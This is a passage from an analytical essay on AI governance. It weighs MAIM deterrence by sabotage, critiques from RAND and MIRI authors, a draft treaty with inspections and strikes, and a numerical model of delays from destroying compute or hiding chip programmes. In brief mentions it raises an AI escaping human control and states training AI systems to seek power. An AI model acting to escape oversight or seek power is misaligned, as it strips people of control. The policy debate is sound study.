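Critch treats backlash as a reason not to act, while Yudkowsky thinks a strong enough act can withstand it. Under MAIM, fear of backlash keeps everyone in check. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed the idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has roughly four steps.

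1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and might even be able to disarm their nuclear forces. A state that built one and lost control of it could get everyone killed.
2. A rival's bid for superintelligence therefore threatens a state's survival whether or not the bid goes as planned.
3. States can spy on large AI projects and disrupt them, so a threatened state will sabotage the project before it finishes.
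4. Every government can foresee this, so none makes the bid.

A state that hoped to reach superintelligence first and then shut down everyone else's projects would be making the kind of bid MAIM is meant to deter. If MAIM works, rivals would stop that state through threats or sabotage before it could act. But each act of sabotage would itself be a smaller unilateral intervention, and its target might rebuild or retaliate.

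Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage to follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference with a project to open attacks on it and then wider hostilities. A state that starts with covert interference gives its rival a chance to back down. They think the world is heading for a crude version of this standoff by default. To make it more stable, they want governments to discuss which projects would provoke them, let each other verify how their data centres are used, and build those centres far from cities.

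### Denial, punishment and pre-emption

Deterring people means making an action look less attractive to them. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion probably won't succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm, such as sanctions, that would leave the other side worse off even if its invasion succeeded. The Cold War nuclear standoff, known as mutual assured destruction (MAD), relied on punishment, because neither side could stop the other's missiles but each could retaliate.

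MAIM takes its name from MAD but relies mainly on denial. A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), helps to explain why. In its model of a nuclear standoff, *V* is what a successful first strike would gain, *I* is the strike's upfront cost, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if the enemy can strike back, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons in time. Striking first is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, *V* must exceed 102 when the strike has a 50% chance of working, and 10,000 when it has a 1% chance. In the paper's AI race, by contrast, a state that builds AGI and controls it dominates everyone else, so rivals have to act before it finishes because they cannot punish it afterwards.

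This difference answers some criticisms of MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made MAD stable, including a clear trigger, certainty about who attacked, and weapons that survive a first strike, and find each missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, not retaliation. It doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike or certainty about who attacked, because a developer who expects somebody to sabotage the project already has a reason to hold back.

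That reply seems right about surviving weapons and known culprits, but it makes a clear trigger more important. A saboteur has to recognise the danger while the rival is still doing research, whereas a state that retaliates can wait until an attack has plainly begun.

Governments could disagree about whether sabotaging a rival's AI project is pre-emptive or preventive. A pre-emptive attack usually responds to an imminent threat, while a preventive attack stops a rival from gaining a capability later. Hendrycks and Khoja compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and count a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat. A government that doubts superintelligence is near would call the same sabotage preventive, and would probably find it harder to excuse.

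### Seven conditions for deterrence

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, tests MAIM against the general theory of deterrence and lists seven conditions.

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, the point that triggers a response.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
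4. Others believe that it is able to carry out its threat.
5. Others believe that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis finds that MAIM's weakest point is its red line. He also doubts that sabotage can do enough damage, or that the damage would outweigh what a state could gain by winning the race. He is less sure about the other two conditions. A state can show its resolve by escalating one step at a time, and cautious leaders may refuse a gamble even if its expected payoff is favorable. However, fear of losing the race could make the same leaders reckless.

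### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this is the last moment at which anyone could react, since some people expect a recursion to move too fast for rivals to respond. A developer could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more research each month, so that no single month's change would justify an attack. This may already be happening. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

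Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. If talks fail to make a red line clear, a rival can learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it has gone too far.

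The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone can recognise a nationwide blackout, even if nobody knows exactly how large a blackout would start a war. With AI, the two sides may disagree about whether the dangerous thing has happened at all. A more exact red line could reduce that disagreement, but one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk people are worried about. The interviewees were divided on whether red lines are a good idea.

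Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but everyone would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja say the inspections they propose could also support earlier red lines if drawing the line at a recursion turned out to be too late.

### Whether rivals could see enough

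Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres could badly mislead a government, because better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for considerably less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and many laboratories contribute to it. More spying may increase tension, since an agent who can monitor a rival's research can also steal it.

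Arnold describes two errors that could follow. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack it. Or it might miss a new design and do nothing until China had won. Each government also knows that the other could attack because of a false alarm, which gives both a reason to strike early.

Inspections would reduce these errors, but Abecassis points out that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. It might have to threaten something easier to see instead, such as ordinary industry, which would look a lot like blackmail.

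Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about espionage, because intelligence agencies spy on rivals anyway and most AI laboratories have lax security. Barnett and Scher add that governments can get better at monitoring and sabotaging rival projects. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than MAD. The commenter thought this mattered little while frontier data centres were few and security was terrible, but expected that governments would eventually have to deal with it.

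### Whether sabotage would do enough

Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delay. Developers whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier copy of the model, and an attack on hardware is unlikely to reach all of it. He has also taken part in tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. Espionage, cyberattacks and even military strikes never halted AI development in the games he had seen. He admits that the sample is limited. The results also depend on what the designers and players assumed about sabotage, so they reflect what informed people expect without testing whether those expectations are right.

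Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation were also sceptical. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their point that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that saboteurs have many weak points to attack. They argue that the leading projects need billions of dollars of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

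The larger the prize, the more often sabotage has to succeed to deter a bid for it. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 100 to a state and that a failed bid loses it 5, the money it has spent. If sabotage stops the bid with probability *q*, bidding is worthwhile whenever 100(1 − *q*) is greater than 5*q*, so sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter it. If failure also brought wider hostilities, raising the total loss to 100, sabotage would only have to work more than half the time. This illustrates Abecassis's worry that when the prize is world dominance, a threat to the project alone probably won't deter anyone. Adding punishment would help, but it would make war more likely.

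The RAND researchers argue that a state that halts its programme voluntarily loses about as much as it would to sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a rival that won't stop. They say that threats against the riskiest methods may push the rival towards safer ones, that protecting the project takes money away from research, and that a rival that protects its project while refusing to negotiate reveals its intentions. They still expect most states to back down. But if the rival only slows down, MAIM causes some net delay, and its value depends on how quickly the rival recovers.

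### Whether anyone would dare

A threat of sabotage also fails if the target can deter the saboteur by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat to show that ambiguity deters. If that threat protects the American power grid, it may also protect American data centres, since China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In that case, China can't enforce MAIM.

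Current norms are another obstacle, because most governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as officials understand what superintelligence means, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are right about that, but by the time it became policy, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do. There might be no comparable demonstration of a superintelligence until it was too late to sabotage it.

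Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear-armed state would go to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", particularly while superintelligence is only a theoretical possibility. But they think states might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. The threat may therefore become believable only once an intelligence explosion is under way, when there is least time to act on it.

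### Does MAIM cause the danger or contain it?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would commit both sides to starting a war under ambiguous conditions. Each would study the other's research with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the state trying to dominate everyone with superintelligence, and that its rivals are defending themselves. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but say these dangers come from superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Clearer red lines, a known escalation ladder and inspections should make a panicked attack less likely.

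Either side could be right, depending on what states would do without MAIM. If they would attack each other's AI projects anyway, it is better that they follow steps everyone understands. If they would otherwise tolerate a rival's progress, teaching them to see it as a reason for war adds a danger. A footnote in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of estimates of preventive conflict and a RAND study of preventive attack at the low end. No state has faced this choice, so past cases can't settle the disagreement.

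### Multiplying the conditions

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, which causes some of the confusion. Oscar Delaney's later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two and gives probabilities for the forecast. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur. Each estimate below is conditional on the ones before it.

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China might think instead that its nuclear weapons will continue to protect it.
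- There is about a 60% chance that China will then take actions that delay American AI by at least six months. It might hold back for fear of escalation, or because it expects to catch up by stealing American models.
- There is about a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war. It might instead think China is bluffing, since many Chinese "final warnings" have come to nothing.

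The first two together have a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6), and all three have about a 25% chance (0.42 × 0.6). Each step seems more likely than not, but the whole chain probably fails. Even if each estimate rose to 80%, the chance of all three would be only about 51%.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but it looks too low for that. As he defines the second step, Chinese attacks would already have caused that delay in 42% of cases, and the 25% is the chance that the United States also gives up the race. His calculation leaves out the possibility, which he mentions separately, that MAIM succeeds because the United States expects sabotage and never races.

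The estimate looks too high as the chance of a durable MAIM regime. Delaney treats whether the regime would last for years or decades as a further question, and gives no figure for it. Someone who gave it a 50% chance of lasting that long would put the chance of a durable regime at about 13%.

### How long it could last

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off destabilising AI projects "for some years", until states can move to a more easily verified arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which shares two authors with the *Triple Risk* paper, had already argued that deterrence could slow AI but not permanently halt it. Better algorithms and chips would gradually weaken deterrence, as they would any other block on AI development, and saboteurs would eventually have no obvious target.

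Security will probably improve as well, partly because a well-funded project can use many AIs to fix its own software. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government that wrongly believed a rival was training its best AI in a particular building could then start a nuclear war. The same paper warns that states might train their AI systems to prevail over an adversary, which could encourage the systems to seek power, though it adds that states would probably do some of this training anyway.

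MAIM can therefore last only if states deliberately remain vulnerable. According to Delaney, one of its policy implications is that laboratories should not adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor a project and disrupt it without bombing it. But weaker security also makes theft easier, and *Superintelligence Strategy* separately calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

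### Resilience, reassurance or a treaty

Two of MAIM's three RAND critics helped to develop alternatives in 2026, and both alternatives would make AI projects harder to sabotage. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, but would also disperse and protect their own in case the promise failed. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment that gives one country mastery. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a more resilient AI ecosystem, along with defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

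Either plan might make war less likely, but Frelinger and Mueller say theirs does not restrict the pace of AI progress. For anyone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, these plans protect projects that need to be stopped.

Patell and Guest would instead try to reduce the rival's fears. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest reply that the United States could try to earn some trust, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its AI systems follow. They admit that governments change their minds, and that a promise made today may not bind a government that later becomes vastly more powerful. But the reassurance would only need to keep China from being afraid enough to start a war. It addresses the fear of conquest, but wouldn't help China if the American AI escaped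 American control.

Scher and colleagues also rely on the threat of force, but their draft treaty puts it under agreed rules. Article XII covers forcible "Protective Actions", which could include narrowly targeted military strikes as a last resort. Partly to prevent misuse, they specify when members may use force, and they say it should stop once the threat has gone. Under MAIM, by contrast, each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far and when to stop attacking.

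Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could lead to a treaty, because wary governments are unlikely to accept a halt that nobody can enforce. Sabotage may well persuade a reluctant state to negotiate. But a state that signs only because its laboratories are vulnerable has a reason to leave the treaty once it can protect them.

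## The case that only accepted limits last

People who hold the fourth view think that any limit that depends on force lasts only as long as people fear that force. They want limits on AI to have legitimacy, meaning that those affected believe the rule-maker had the right to impose them, and so comply without being forced each time.

### Three reasons to obey

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd gives three reasons a person or state might obey a rule. They may fear punishment (coercion), expect to gain by obeying (self-interest), or believe that they ought to obey (legitimacy).

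A ruler who relies on coercion has to spend heavily on surveillance and enforcement, and can expect little obedience when nobody is watching. Each use of force also breeds resentment, which makes people less likely to comply freely the next time. Compliance based on self-interest needs less policing but is unreliable, since a country that accepts a limit on AI training in exchange for chips may reconsider once it can make its own. Legitimacy takes more resources than coercion at first but fewer in the long run, because obeying becomes a habit and people need a special reason to break the rule.

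Hurd describes what people believe, so a rule can be legitimate in this sense and still be unjust. He also warns that you can't infer the motive from the behaviour. A government that has kept to a ban for five years may believe in it or may be frightened, and other governments might not find out which until the inspections lapse.

### Evidence from policing

The best-known evidence that legitimacy changes behaviour comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. For his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and fear of getting caught made less difference than legitimacy did. Tyler also found that people judge authorities largely by whether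 they act fairly, which researchers call procedural justice.

These are correlations, and people brought up to respect authority might both trust the police and obey the law without one causing the other. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, found no good evidence that fairer policing makes people more law-abiding by raising the legitimacy of the police. They argue that people's views of the police are shaped over a lifetime by history, culture and family, not just by a few encounters with officers.

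In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned half of 120 high-crime streets in three American cities to officers with 40 hours of training in fair treatment. Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. The trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher for fairness. They also made fewer arrests, and over nine months crime fell on their streets relative to the others.

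Fair treatment can reduce crime, but legitimacy may not be the reason. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a review of 28 studies of police training. Fairer treatment multiplied the odds of compliance and cooperation by 1.62, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 62%. The estimated effect on perceived legitimacy was nearly as large, but it was so uncertain that there may have been no effect.

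Governments differ from motorists, and nobody has run an experiment like this on them. Nagin and Telep doubt that polite policing reduces theft and violence, partly because people already accept the laws against those crimes, whoever enforces them. This point may even strengthen the argument when it is applied to AI. A ban on training large AI models has no such history of acceptance, so the standing of whoever imposes it would matter more.

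### What it costs to do without acceptance

If Hurd is right, the less people accept a rule, the more monitoring and force it needs for as long as it lasts. Suppose ten developers could build a dangerous AI, and each one that rejects a ban has an independent 2% chance per year of evading it. If all ten reject the ban, the chance that nobody evades it for ten years is about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). If eight come to accept it and never try to evade it, the chance rises to 67% (0.98²⁰). To reach 67% while all ten still reject the ban, the enforcer would have to cut each developer's yearly chance of evasion from 2% to 0.4% for the whole decade.

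Enforcing limits on AI also gets harder as better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that anything below 100 could be quite difficult to find. To find centres that small, inspectors need sales records, interviews with technicians, help from the local police and employees willing to report their bosses. A cooperative government can supply most of this, but one that regards the ban as an attack won't, and its citizens may see informers as traitors.

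### What might make limits acceptable

The police officers in the experiment learned to let people speak, decide neutrally, show respect and make their motives clear. Most proposals for winning acceptance of AI limits apply similar principles to states.

Accepted limits start with evidence, shown before anyone uses force. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate how such evidence could change a government's calculation. Someone who favours racing might score mutual restraint at 3 for each side, racing alone at 4, racing together at 2 and being left behind at 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower racing alone to 3 and racing together to 1, because they count the risk of catastrophe and doubt that the winner would dominate everyone. Only the order of the numbers matters. A state that trusts its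 rival to hold back now gains nothing by racing, although one that expects its rival to race would still join in. But a government that first hears of the danger from the country that has just disabled its data centres will probably take the warning for an excuse.

The enforcer would also have to accept the limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when a state races, it persuades its rivals to race too. If the United States destroyed everyone else's chips and kept training AI itself, a country that had never wanted superintelligence might start a secret programme to protect itself.

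People who share in the benefits of a limit have something to lose if it collapses. If a ban took AI tools away from a country's hospitals and the country got nothing in return, its customs officers might not look very hard for smuggled chips.

Who decides also matters. A state may accept a limit set by a body it belongs to, but fight the same limit if Washington ordered it. Even a state that hasn't been attacked may object to the precedent, since it could be next. People also need a way to appeal decisions or get the rules revised. If an enforcer mistakes a weather-forecasting centre for a secret AI project and shuts it down, the owners may hide the next one if they can't appeal.

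### MIRI's draft treaty

Of the proposals discussed so far, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to put these ideas into practice. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs below 10²² need no permission, but any run between 10²² and the relevant ceiling needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who check that the developer uses only techniques from an approved list.

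Within 120 days, members must register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

Members wouldn't have to trust each other's declarations. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show what the registered chips were doing, and monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If there were credible evidence of a secret project, the treaty's governing council could order a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. Each country could face up to 20 of these a year. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

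The draft has most of the features that might win acceptance. Its limits bind the United States and China, and members can keep using existing AI and buying chips. A member accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, and all members meet every three years to review how the treaty is working.

The draft is weakest on who decides. At first only the United States and China sit on the council. Other members can suggest amendments, but the council may ignore them, and its own amendments take effect as soon as its members agree. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and keeps decisions quick. They leave room for more states to join the council, but until that happens, most of the world would have to accept a regime that two countries run.

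### Force inside the treaty

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to a country that refuses to join. They would also need authorisation to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, a category that includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. Even a country with no interest in superintelligence could need permission to import those processors.

A member also cannot escape the limits by leaving. It must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it then works towards superintelligence, the others may attack it. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

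The draft allows any member with credible evidence to attack alone and without a prior vote, as long as the attack is a last resort, necessary and proportionate. The member must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate or treat the attack as a provocation, but countries that never joined have made no such promise.

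People who favour a pivotal act and people who favour this treaty therefore agree that somebody may have to use force, but disagree about who may authorise it and under what rules. Barnett and Scher expect an agreed halt to have international legitimacy and a low risk of war. They expect an American bid to control AI to break international norms, start an arms race and carry a high risk of war. These are their own judgements, and they work for an organisation that campaigns for the halt.

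### Whether consent would come in time

Agreement may come too late. The START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Talks of that length starting now would end in late 2035, later than any of the experts' median dates for AI that does AI research by itself.

Limits on AI development already have some support. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

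Governments have moved much less. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. The US Treasury Secretary has ruled out a pause, and even the AI Kill Switch Act falls far short of a ban on training new models.

Barnett and Scher would deal with this by separating the ability to halt from the decision to halt. They want governments to build an "Off Switch" now, with the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. Someone who opposes a halt today might still agree that it should be possible. Building the switch now could save years, though a rival might see a national system for tracking and shutting down chips as preparation for something else.

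Perhaps force could come first and acceptance later. Hurd observes that many governments people now accept, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy, began by coercing their populations. If so, an imposed limit on AI needn't stay illegitimate. But the enforcer would have to maintain the limit while opinion changed, and each new use of force might delay acceptance.

### Vetoes and the last few evaders

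Even a treaty signed in time could fail to restrain its strongest members. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council acts only when all its members agree, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Each would still have its own spies and could attack the other. To restrain these two leading developers, the treaty would then rely on much the same fear of attack as MAIM.

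The vetoes make the limits hard to tighten as well as loosen, which matters because the ceiling on training has to fall if algorithms keep improving. The treaty's technical director can lower the ceiling at once in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless both countries agree. The ban on AI research is supposed to make such cuts less necessary.

Some people will never agree to a limit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The world has so far survived those four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think it would not survive one superintelligence built too early. In the example of the ten developers, the two that still reject the ban have a 33% chance of breaking it within ten years and a 70% chance within thirty.

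Acceptance would help an enforcer catch violators. If eight of ten possible violators accept the limits, the enforcer can watch the other two far more closely, and the eight have reason to pass on what they know. Acceptance would help least against a small group working on a new kind of AI that doesn't need many chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such a project might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which would leave inspectors and friendly governments little to look for.

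## How much time an act buys once others respond: a worked model

The four positions disagree about what people would do after an intervention, and we can use a simple model to see which of those disagreements matter most. The model is illustrative, and only its growth rates come from measurements.

Suppose the world's AI compute (its chips and data centres) grows by a factor *g* each year, and that somebody could build a dangerous AI once the total reaches *K* times today's level. With no intervention, that takes ln *K* / ln *g* years. Now suppose an act destroys a share *f* of all compute, after which the total grows by a factor *h* each year. What remains has to grow by a factor of *K*/(1 − *f*) instead of *K*. The net delay, meaning the time the act adds once we count the reactions to it, is:

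net delay = [ln *K* + ln(1/(1 − *f*))] / ln *h* − ln *K* / ln *g*

If *K* = 100, *g* = 2.5 and *f* = 0.9, the danger arrives in 5.0 years without the act. With the act, compute has to grow a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold, and how long that takes depends on *h*.

- If growth stays at 2.5, the danger arrives in 7.5 years, so the act buys 2.5 years.
- If rivals react by raising growth to 4, the danger arrives in 5.0 years and the act buys nothing. (It actually loses about two weeks.)
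- If the act cuts growth to 1.5, for instance by stopping most chip production, the danger arrives in 17.0 years and the act buys 12.

The break-even point is *h* = 3.95. Any faster growth than that makes the net delay negative, which is what Critch fears.

### Why later growth matters more than the damage

With growth unchanged, destroying 99% of the world's compute causes a delay of 5.0 years, compared with 2.5 years for destroying 90%. Cutting growth to 1.5x a year without destroying any chips causes a delay of 6.3 years.

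Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years. To delay AI that long by destruction alone, an act would have to destroy all but about a trillionth of today's compute, which is far less than one chip. If enforcement after the act stops growth altogether, the formula no longer applies and the delay lasts as long as growth is stopped.

Repeated sabotage of the kind MAIM threatens can also gain more time than a single large attack. A saboteur who destroys 30% of compute every year cuts compute growth from 2.5x to 1.75x a year and gains 3.2 years, though that takes about eight successful attacks.

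Even the 2.5-year delay from a single blow is a generous estimate, because it assumes the act cuts both the stock of chips and chip production by 90%. If the factories survived and their output kept rising as before, in the following year they would make one and a half times as much compute as the whole world has today. By the time the danger was due, the destroyed chips would be less than 1% of the total, and the delay would be about four days. This scenario is worth taking seriously because, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI compute even if no chip ever wore out. New data centres would take longer than four days to build, but an act that spares the factories mostly destroys chips that new production would soon far outnumber.

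The 12-year delay also requires somebody to hold growth down to 1.5 for all 17 years. If enforcement collapses after two years and growth goes back to 2.5, the delay shrinks to 3.6 years. If growth jumps to 4 at that point, the delay is 1.4 years.

### How fast compute is growing

The value of 2.5 for *g* comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by this factor every year, doubling about every nine months. The figure covers only new chips, but the total computing power of all chips in existence will eventually grow at the same rate if sales keep growing this fast.

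Other measures are higher. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, and the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports the latest figure, that compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which is close to the rate in the example. With *K* and *f* unchanged, the three main rates give these results.

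| Growth measured | *g* | Years to danger with no act | Years bought if growth is unchanged | Break-even *h* | Years bought if growth falls to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.95 | 12.0 |
| Total compute | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 13.2 |
| Frontier training runs | 5 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 14.2 |

When compute is already growing quickly, people recover from the damage sooner but find it harder to cancel the delay by racing. Slowing growth is worth slightly more.

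A frightened government could push growth to 4 only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and argues that growing total compute fourfold a year from there would require spending to more than double annually. Sales have grown faster than fourfold before, but when the industry was much smaller. According to Epoch AI, the compute added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips.

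After an attack that destroyed 90% of everything, people would be rebuilding from a smaller base with designs and engineers they already had, so a few years of very fast growth seem plausible. Five years seem much less plausible. If growth rises to 4x a year for two years and then returns to 2.5x, the act delays development by 1.5 years instead of 2.5. The same surge also shortens the delay by a year if it comes before the act because rivals have heard about the plan. On these numbers, backlash in the form of racing can easily remove much of a short delay, but it has to be large and sustained to eliminate it.

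### A hidden programme

So far the model has treated the world's compute as one total. But an enforcer might keep visible compute down by force while a hidden programme grows elsewhere. If that programme starts with 1% of today's total, it has to grow 10,000-fold to reach the dangerous level. That takes 13.3 years if it doubles every year and 8.4 years if it triples. Without enforcement, the danger would have arrived in 5.0 years, so the enforcer has delayed it by 8.3 years in the first case and 3.4 years in the second.

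We can check the 1% starting point against chip smuggling. The chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of around 20 million H100s, so 1% would be about 200,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by then, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world total. But they were hiding the chips from American export officials, and hiding them from someone prepared to bomb the building would be harder.

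*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates how many chips an inspector could account for. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest probably can be too, which leaves on the order of a million, or about 5%, unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A programme that started with 5% would need 11.0 years if it doubled each year, or 6.9 if it tripled. Starting with five times as many chips saves only about two years, so here too the growth rate matters more than the starting point.

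The AI Futures Project reached a similar answer for its *AI 2040* scenario, in which the United States and China let inspectors in and order their chip companies to cooperate. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a military programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisively dangerous. An enforcer acting alone would have neither the inspections nor the companies' cooperation, and would presumably miss more chips.

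It is also unclear how a hidden programme would double every year. If the enforcer has closed the chip factories, the programme must make its own chips or use those it has already hidden. But it might not need new chips. If better algorithms cut the computation required by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, 200,000 hidden chips would become dangerous in the same 8.4 years without anyone adding to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year, which would put the date between 5.1 and 13.3 years away.

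Those rates come from a world in which thousands of researchers work openly and copy one another, and researchers in a bunker would probably do worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader in AI. In the calibrated version, 81% of that country's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If an act stopped the leaders, the country would lose that source of new ideas. The 81% depends on the model's assumptions and was not measured, but the effect is real enough to count in the enforcer's favour.

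### What the model leaves out

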